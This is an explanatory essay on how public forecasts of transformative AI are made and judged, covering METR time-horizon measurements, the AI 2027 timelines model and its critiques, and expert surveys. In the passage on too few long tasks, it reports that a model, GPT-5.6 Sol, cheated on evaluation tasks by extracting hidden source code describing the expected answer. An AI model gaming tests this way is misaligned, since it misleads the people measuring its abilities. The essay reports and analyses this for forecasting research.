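# Epistemic standards in public forecasts of transformative AI and social upheaval

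## Who forecasts transformative AI, and what they predict

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Researchers, professional forecasters, company heads and investors publish estimates of when it will arrive, along with claims that it will cure diseases, replace office workers or kill everyone. Most published dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a narrower idea that means AI able to do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions of AGI differ, so a date means little without the forecaster's definition. Forecasters call an estimate of the arrival date a timeline. It usually consists of a median year, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and a range around it.

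Published timelines run from 2027 to 2116. Part of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast the technology moves. Much of the rest comes from forecasters answering different questions under the same name. Readers add to the confusion when they mistake a story or a warning for an estimate.

### Forecasts, scenarios, warnings and promises

A forecast, in the strict sense, assigns a probability to an event happening by a given date. The AI Futures Project, a research group whose members build numerical models of AI progress, published one on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In January 2028 anyone can check whether it has. One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy if they said 50%, but a few dozen outcomes provide a track record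 to judge them by.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which AI comes to automate AI research, with one ending in which the companies race on and another in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented this scenario as "one of many possible futures", and later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, while their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median of a forecast can easily differ. For example, someone who gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over the following decades, has a mode of 2027 and a median at the end of 2029.

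Detail also makes a forecast less likely to come true. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each will all happen only about 35% of the time. Co-author Eli Lifland accepted this tradeoff in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said a vague account is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people a hypothesis to examine, even if it is improbable. Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means events would move more slowly in about four cases out of five.

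People issue warnings to prompt action, and even a small probability of harm can justify one. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. It gave no date or probability. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount that less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, invoked the statement as the word of "scientists and experts", passing over deep divisions among those experts.

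People who make promises about AI can influence the outcome, and they often have something to sell. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that technological progress follows an exponential curve towards a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". He may be right, but his position gives him both inside knowledge and a motive to promote AI, and an outsider cannot easily tell which one shaped his forecast.

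Many statements mix warning with forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a world in which a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government is six months away. His remark gives a timeframe but no numerical probability.

### What the date is a date for

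Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish forecasts of capability, deployment and social change in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked. A capability exists once a single system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms put that capability into widely used products and working routines. Social change has begun when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become measurable at scale. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. The length of the gaps between these stages depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into firms, professions and governments.

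In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists several things people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer alter the course of events, and until everyone is dead. A record of one person's forecasts can mix such meanings. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives medians for Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, of about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020, and 2030 by November 2020. The group inferred the first two from his probabilities for human-level machine intelligence by 2040, but the third comes from a remark about a "point of no return". Some of the twenty-year drop within 2020 may therefore reflect a change in which event was being forecast.

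### The producers

Modelling groups such as the AI Futures Project use measured trends to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. They draw on data from Epoch AI, which tracks computing power and test scores, and METR, a nonprofit that estimates, among other things, how long a task AI systems can complete on their own.

Survey researchers ask experts for their forecasts. The largest recent survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions). The answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

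Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine estimates from anyone who submits them. Each question has resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the outcome. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead were as reliable at telling which events would happen as ordinary forecasters predicting 60 days ahead. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. But the Cup's questions resolve within a season, and neither people nor machines have yet shown comparable skill on questions that take decades to resolve.

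Company heads are closer to the work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in multiple fields within one to two years. Investors make forecasts both in print and through their investments, and Sarma and colleagues count large technology firms' spending as an implicit forecast. They acknowledge that this evidence is weak because the biggest spenders often make the boldest claims, and a firm may spend only because it fears that a rival will develop transformative AI first.

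Academic critics dispute different parts of these forecasts. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, argues that today's language models lack what human-level intelligence needs, though in 2024 he too estimated that reaching it would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly doubt that society will change as fast as AI does.

### Probability, calibration and reference classes

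These forecasters all assign probabilities to an event that will happen once or never, so each probability is a degree of belief. If a bride puts a 70% chance on rain at her wedding, the figure measures how strongly she expects rain that day and helps her decide whether to hire a tent.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a dispatcher tells customers that their parcels each have a 90% chance of arriving today. He is well calibrated if nine in ten of those parcels arrive, and overconfident if only six in ten do. Checking calibration requires many resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of them about AGI as one of the field's main defects.

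A reference class is the set of past cases from which one takes a starting probability. A couple planning a new kitchen could base their starting estimate of how long it will take on their neighbours' kitchens or on whole-house renovations. The two sets would give different answers, and the couple could not calculate which one to use. Choosing a reference class is most of the difficulty in forecasting transformative AI. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after first adoption, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and AI resembles both cases in some respects.

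### Where the estimates stand

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder". Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, the group had turned to a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, which it forecast for some point in 2027, earlier than either median.

The largest single cause was a METR report of 5 November. METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the probability of a figure that high at under 4%. Such a surprising observation is a reason to doubt the model,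 but also some reason to doubt the observation. As Mother Jones reported, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and OpenAI, with richer data and a similar metric, found only a small increase at its own laboratory. Lifland and colleagues themselves included the caveat "if they're right".

Their dates are also conditional. In August the members of the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and conceded that they had been unclear about this before. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives an example of a conditional question: if the Democrats win the next election, how does that affect the chance of a stock market crash? Just as the answer is not a prediction of who will win, a 2027 date that assumes no deliberate slowdown is not a prediction of whether governments or companies will impose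 one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI much later, with a median of 2050, according to the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). The panel's members answered in April and May, before the METR report. Lee compares the panel's definition of AGI with the closing prediction of the *State of AI Report* by the investor Nathan Benaich. That prediction reads, in full, "AGI 2027", and Benaich gave no definition.

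| Forecaster and date | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
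| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, after the METR report | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Benaich, October 2026, in Lee | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | Models at the level of Nobel laureates in multiple fields | One to two years |
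| Metaculus, early 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI by the platform's criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | About 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, June 2026, in Lee | AI that beats a top-tenth professional on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
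| The same survey | Full automation of labour, which also requires deployment | 2116 |

The forecasts in the last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. That gap is larger than the one between the boldest modellers' forecasts and the expert panel's median.

### From Henry Adams to the present dispute

Forecasters have long dated technological upheavals by extending curves. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A quantity that doubles every ten years never becomes infinite, however long it grows. To reach infinity by a fixed date, each doubling must take less time than the one before, which forecasters now call superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes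 ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the idea its modern form in 1983, when he argued that a technological "singularity" was more certain than the process that would bring it about. Ten years later he named three mechanisms, which were accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion of machines improving machines, and competition, since nobody would want to be second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil conceded that any one technology grows along an S-curve and levels off, but held that each successor climbs more steeply, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He put the Singularity in the mid-2040s. His work directly influenced present forecasting. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits Kurzweil, along with Hans Moravec and Shane Legg,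 with pioneering the method of estimating from the human brain how much computing power AGI needs, then finding the year when that much will be available.

Fisher and Severini build on this history by dividing the field into transformationalists, who expect AI to reach AGI and remake society, and skeptics, who do not. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think this outcome is inevitable, while weak ones such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom think it is probable. Weak skeptics also make long-run predictions, but they use different curves. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict that far ahead, and the economist Daron Acemoglu accordingly limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. Skeptics' curves have also failed. In 2005, Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the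 United States it has since passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini argue that the camps disagree far more about history and philosophy than about the technology. Each camp must decide whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can predict, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that slow them. Fisher and Severini argue that science cannot prove the answer to any of these questions. Sarma and colleagues offer some support for this view, observing that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

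The argument is weaker against the near-term forecasts. Fisher and Severini hold that anyone who expects AGI soon must show that technology will keep growing exponentially. In their simplest method, however, Lifland and colleagues extend the recent rate of improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line, and still get a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Their method depends on a reliable measurement of the present rate, which is a technical matter. Lifland's median for that milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027, mostly because of one such measurement. The historical dispute matters more to the question of how quickly such a system, once it exists, would change hospitals, courts and factories.

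## How a measured trend is turned into a date

Most of the modelling behind near-term dates starts from METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. To get a date, a forecaster fits a trend to the horizons of successive systems, decides how long a horizon the milestone requires, and calculates when the trend will reach it. The arithmetic is simple, but the forecaster's choices can move the date by years.

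### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. Where it has no reliable human time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. The AI system then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

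Systems fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the decline. METR's software finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. A task of length h always has a 50% chance. If h is four hours and β is 1, a one-hour task has a chance of 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%, so the 80% horizon is one hour.

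A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, and the system usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks vary. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from professionals who, like new hires, had no background knowledge of each task, so an employee who knew the code would need less time.

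Horizons also differ between kinds of task. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### The choice of fitting window

METR plots the time horizons of leading systems on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that the doubling time depends heavily on the date at which the line starts.

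Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings, since log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from May 2026 |
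|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 665 days | March 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 443 days | July 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 300 days | March 2027 |

The longest and shortest windows give dates a year apart. The trend from the long window is less sensitive to a temporary burst of progress, but it has recently been too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by the spring.

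The short window follows the recent pace, but it contains few systems, and nobody knows whether the pace will last. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* says the recent rate suggests a median forecast of three years to AGI. It also predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies use a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward.

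Changing the tasks can also change the trend. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Two versions of GPT-4 had time horizons 35% and 57% shorter on the new set, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. METR considers the new set an improvement but thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the choice of tasks.

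### Too few long tasks

METR has the least data on long tasks, which are the ones it needs to measure the best current systems. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of those. It estimated the rest, and about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. None takes over 30 hours, so an extrapolation to 167 hours goes far beyond the tasks METR has tested. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

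METR was already short of tasks in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the test set for having only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, which the best systems' horizons moved through that year.

With so little data at the top of the range, the fitted curve can give odd results. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. One of its researchers then altered the data so that the system passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better performance, and the horizon fell to nine hours. Removing a few failures on easy tasks had made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. When the researcher used the original results but left out the tasks METR has made public, the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes.

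Cheating causes a much larger uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public system it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Scoring cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The lowest and highest are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the post-2024 rate and two and a half years at the post-2019 rate.

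METR argues in its defence that the slope of the trend matters more than any single point. Its tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, so an error in one system's horizon barely changes the slope. If METR overstated every horizon by a factor of two, the slope would stay the same and the forecast date would be off by only one doubling time. But an error confined to long tasks would change the slope. METR concedes that if it has systematically misjudged the length of its long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

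### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known attempt to turn these measurements into a date is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the AI 2027 scenario. It estimates when an AI company will develop a "superhuman coder". A company has reached this point when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many coding agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing its tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes that neither governments nor companies deliberately slow development.

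Their simpler method extends METR's trend. Its main inputs are below, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that each doubling takes as long as the last | 45% | 50% |
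| Chance that each takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Companies' lead over their public releases, subtracted at the end | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real projects. He raised this to ten working years (of 2,000 hours each) on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than company work and its contractors are slower than the best engineers who already know the code.

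Each run of the simulation draws a value for every uncertain input, picks one of the growth curves and calculates how much progress remains. It then moves forward day by day. AI gradually speeds up research, so later days bring more progress than earlier ones. The arrival dates from many runs form a distribution, and in April 2025 its median was 2027 for both forecasters.

The exponential case, in which every doubling takes equally long, is easy to check by hand. Ten working years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon of 15 minutes. Growth by that factor takes 16.3 doublings, which at 4.5 months each take 73 months and end in 2031. The simulation gives earlier dates because it adds AI's contribution to research.

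Lifland put more weight on a second method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts at the point when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to gain each ability still missing. At the 2024 pace of progress, his medians were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases, 6 for working without feedback, 1.4 for parallel projects, 1.7 for specialised skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked.

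This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. The forecasting company FutureSearch used its own estimates in the same model and got January 2032, according to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. Personal judgement alone made a difference of about five years. Lifland's median was 2030 after he allowed for factors outside his models.

### What happens when every doubling takes less time

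The superexponential curve can bring the date forward by years. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/0.1, or 10T. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon passes every finite length within 45 months of April 2025, or by January 2029.

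If growth is superexponential, the required horizon hardly affects the forecast date. Lifland's interval for that horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years, a ratio of about 15,000 to one. Exponential growth reaches the two ends of that interval in 42 and 104 months, while superexponential growth reaches them in 28 and 41 months.

The starting horizon also has little effect on the most likely arrival date. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the computational physicist titotal, describes an experiment in which a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The change adds almost 36 doublings, but on the superexponential curve with the central inputs, they delay Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months. Beyond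 the 45th month, the formula stops giving meaningful results, and titotal got a complex number when calculating the horizon for 2030.

Lifland partly answered the nanosecond experiment in the appendix to his forecast with Jurkovic. He thought acceleration was more plausible at longer horizons, so anyone who starts the simulation at a much shorter horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth. The reply is fair, but it does not make the curve any more sensitive to the required horizon, about which Lifland was extremely uncertain.

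### titotal's objections

titotal's main complaint was that Lifland and Jurkovic had weak grounds for choosing this curve. They had argued that, for people, moving from one-day to two-day tasks is harder than moving from one-month to two-month tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which can learn from many more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

They had also noted that METR's doubling time was 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with seven months since 2019. But a one-off boost, or a switch to a faster exponential, would produce the same data. They also argued that companies had begun releasing systems sooner after training them. titotal showed that this supported the opposite conclusion, because if older systems had waited longer for release, later progress had been slower than the release dates suggested. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

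The text also did not match the code in several places. Lifland and Jurkovic described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, which put saturation in 2026. titotal found no such fit in the code, which used a range of dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. titotal first called the description a falsehood, then found the forecasters' ranges in a table and apologised, but still thought the text gave the wrong impression. The runs labelled "exponential" were superexponential in practice, because AI sped up research in every run. A widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" had not come from the model, and its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, whereas the model used 10%.

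titotal then ran the equation for research speed-ups backwards from 2025. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

Other curves fit the same data. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable parameters, and they matched the past data almost equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each based on a plausible view of which data to trust, and their predictions for when superhuman coders would arrive ranged from 2026 to never.

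METR had tested some alternatives itself and found that an exponential fits horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a finite date. But newer data have not settled which curve is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from February 2026, compares an exponential, two faster curves and one that levels off. All four have a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result) of 0.067. A METR researcher commented that data going back to 2019 would probably favour an exponential or something slightly faster, but a refit with the older data still separated the curves very little. Because the measurements are compatible with several curves, the choice between them has to come from an argument about how AI develops.

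### The replies and the revised models

Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He acknowledged several of the mistakes, promised to correct the text and offered titotal a $500 bounty for finding them. He still regarded superhuman coders by 2027 as a serious possibility. At first he did not expect the critique to move his median significantly, but he later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

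Lifland defended the shape of the curve by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. He admitted that his choice of function was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He wrote that even someone who ruled out this kind of acceleration but accepted the rest of the model should give more than a 10% chance to superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

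The physicist replied that, with the central inputs, the horizon eventually grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff barely change in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately, so it is unclear what would cause the jump. Lifland's argument supports expecting later doublings to be easier, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure in particular, and the date depends heavily on that figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45.

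Lifland's argument about RE-Bench was stronger than titotal's. titotal had fitted a curve to the scores without fixing a maximum, and it levelled off at about 0.5, close to the scores AI already had. Lifland objected that this ceiling made no sense because reference solutions score 1.0. But he conceded that the model might be better without RE-Bench.

By the time the critique appeared, Lifland had revised the model in response to another reader's suggestions. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 for the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the benchmarks-and-gaps method. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which accounted for 13 months of the delay in the time-horizon method.

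Lifland also replaced the fixed 10% with a range of values, which titotal called a clear improvement. But the revised model let superexponential growth begin partway through a run. By titotal's estimate, the chance that a run would become superexponential at some point rose from about 40% to about 90%, with no new evidence to support the increase.

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in the equation for research speed-ups. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when superhuman coders arrive. Halfway there, the intended formula gives a multiplier of 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made their median forecast about nine months too early.

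The bug also seems to explain the strange result for 2022. When the faulty formula is extended back in time, the multiplier falls towards zero, which would mean that research barely progresses without AI. In the intended formula, the multiplier levels off at 1, the pace of human researchers working alone.

The AI Futures Project replaced the whole model in the same month and cautioned that nobody should trust this or any other model completely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the new model, attributes the later dates in significant part to the project expecting AI to speed up research less before full automation.

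The forecast still depends on the shape of the curve. METR points out that changing one parameter in the new model, which controls how quickly successive doublings become easier, can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for estimating this parameter.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

Lifland defended the original model as the "least bad" one. He thought publishing it let others see where the dates came from and build on the work, and he challenged critics to produce something better. titotal declined, expecting any alternative to be very shaky too, and advised people to choose plans that would work however AI turned out.

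Readers of the exchange were divided. One objected that being the best forecast available does not make a forecast good. This reader thought that forecasters who pick the parameters that feel right, when the result is very sensitive to them, might as well draw the graph by hand. Another thought the forecasters had used the model to check that their views did not conflict with known trends, and had never derived those views from it. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the inputs to fit his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent. But Kokotajlo had moved his own date back to 2028 in significant part because of the model.

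Planning for every outcome still requires probabilities. A government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend preparing for superhuman coders within two years, and the amount implies a view of how likely they are. One reader made a similar point to titotal, arguing that extreme uncertainty should leave room for superhuman coders arriving in 2027, and that failing to prepare for fast progress could also go badly wrong.

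titotal's stronger point was about presentation. A guess looks more like a measurement once it comes with a simulation and a graph. Lifland had considered a prominent warning that many inputs were matters of judgement, but he worried that some readers would then dismiss the forecast as useless. He and Jurkovic added one in December 2025, eight months after publication.

The model is more useful for showing how the date depends on its assumptions than for settling the date. Anyone who doubts the 10% reduction can change it and see how the date changes. Open code also makes mistakes easier to find. Outsiders could test a 15-nanosecond start or look for the missing RE-Bench fit only because Lifland and Jurkovic had published their code. Readers can't check a forecast that says only "AGI 2027" in this way.

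## How experts are asked, and how the question shapes the answer

Surveyors ask people who know about AI for a probability or a year, then combine the answers into a single figure. This requires no simulation or growth curve, but the result can still shift by decades depending on whom they invite, how they define the event and how they pool the answers. It also depends on who replies.

### Who gets an invitation, and who answers

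The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016, inviting researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports on the first round, in which 352 of 1,634 researchers (21%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, which drew on six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 replies, from 15% of the people contacted.

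Because so many people did not reply, those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to be in the sample. Grace and colleagues paid respondents, gave few hints about the subject in advance, and found that most groups replied at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This is some evidence that people with strong views did not dominate the sample, but it also means that most respondents were forecasting an event they had not thought about at length.

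An earlier survey, for which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom collected 170 replies in 2012 and 2013, had a more lopsided sample. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI and was also the most enthusiastic about replying. Only 29 respondents were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

Forecasts vary with who is asked. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences and found that every forecast differed significantly by conference. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. In the first three AI Impacts surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected human-level machines significantly sooner than those with a first degree from North America.

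AI Impacts published its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that supply the names.

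Interviews with company staff don't fill that gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that mainly people with something to say agreed to take part, and that the series over-represents safety teams.

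Some researchers choose experts who specialize in risk. Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and nine worked at a frontier AI company. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, as IDM reports in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. People who study AI risks probably worry about them more than other researchers do. The study also defined catastrophe broadly, counting losses above $100 billion.

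### Every task or every job

AI Impacts asks about human-level machines in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year when the pooled chance of each reaches 50%.

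| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Yet the forecast date for all jobs is always at least 56 years after the date for all tasks. The survey's definitions of both milestones include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." This rules out the explanation, which some summaries give, that full automation comes later because it also requires deployment.

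Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all occupations. If both questions describe nearly the same event, at least one of the dates is a poor guide even to what researchers believe.

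Experts' forecasts of the same event can change with the format of the question. AI Impacts gave half its respondents a set of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely the event was by each. It gave the other half probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take for the event to become that likely. In 2023, answers to the first format implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, and answers to the second implied the same chance within 17 years. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

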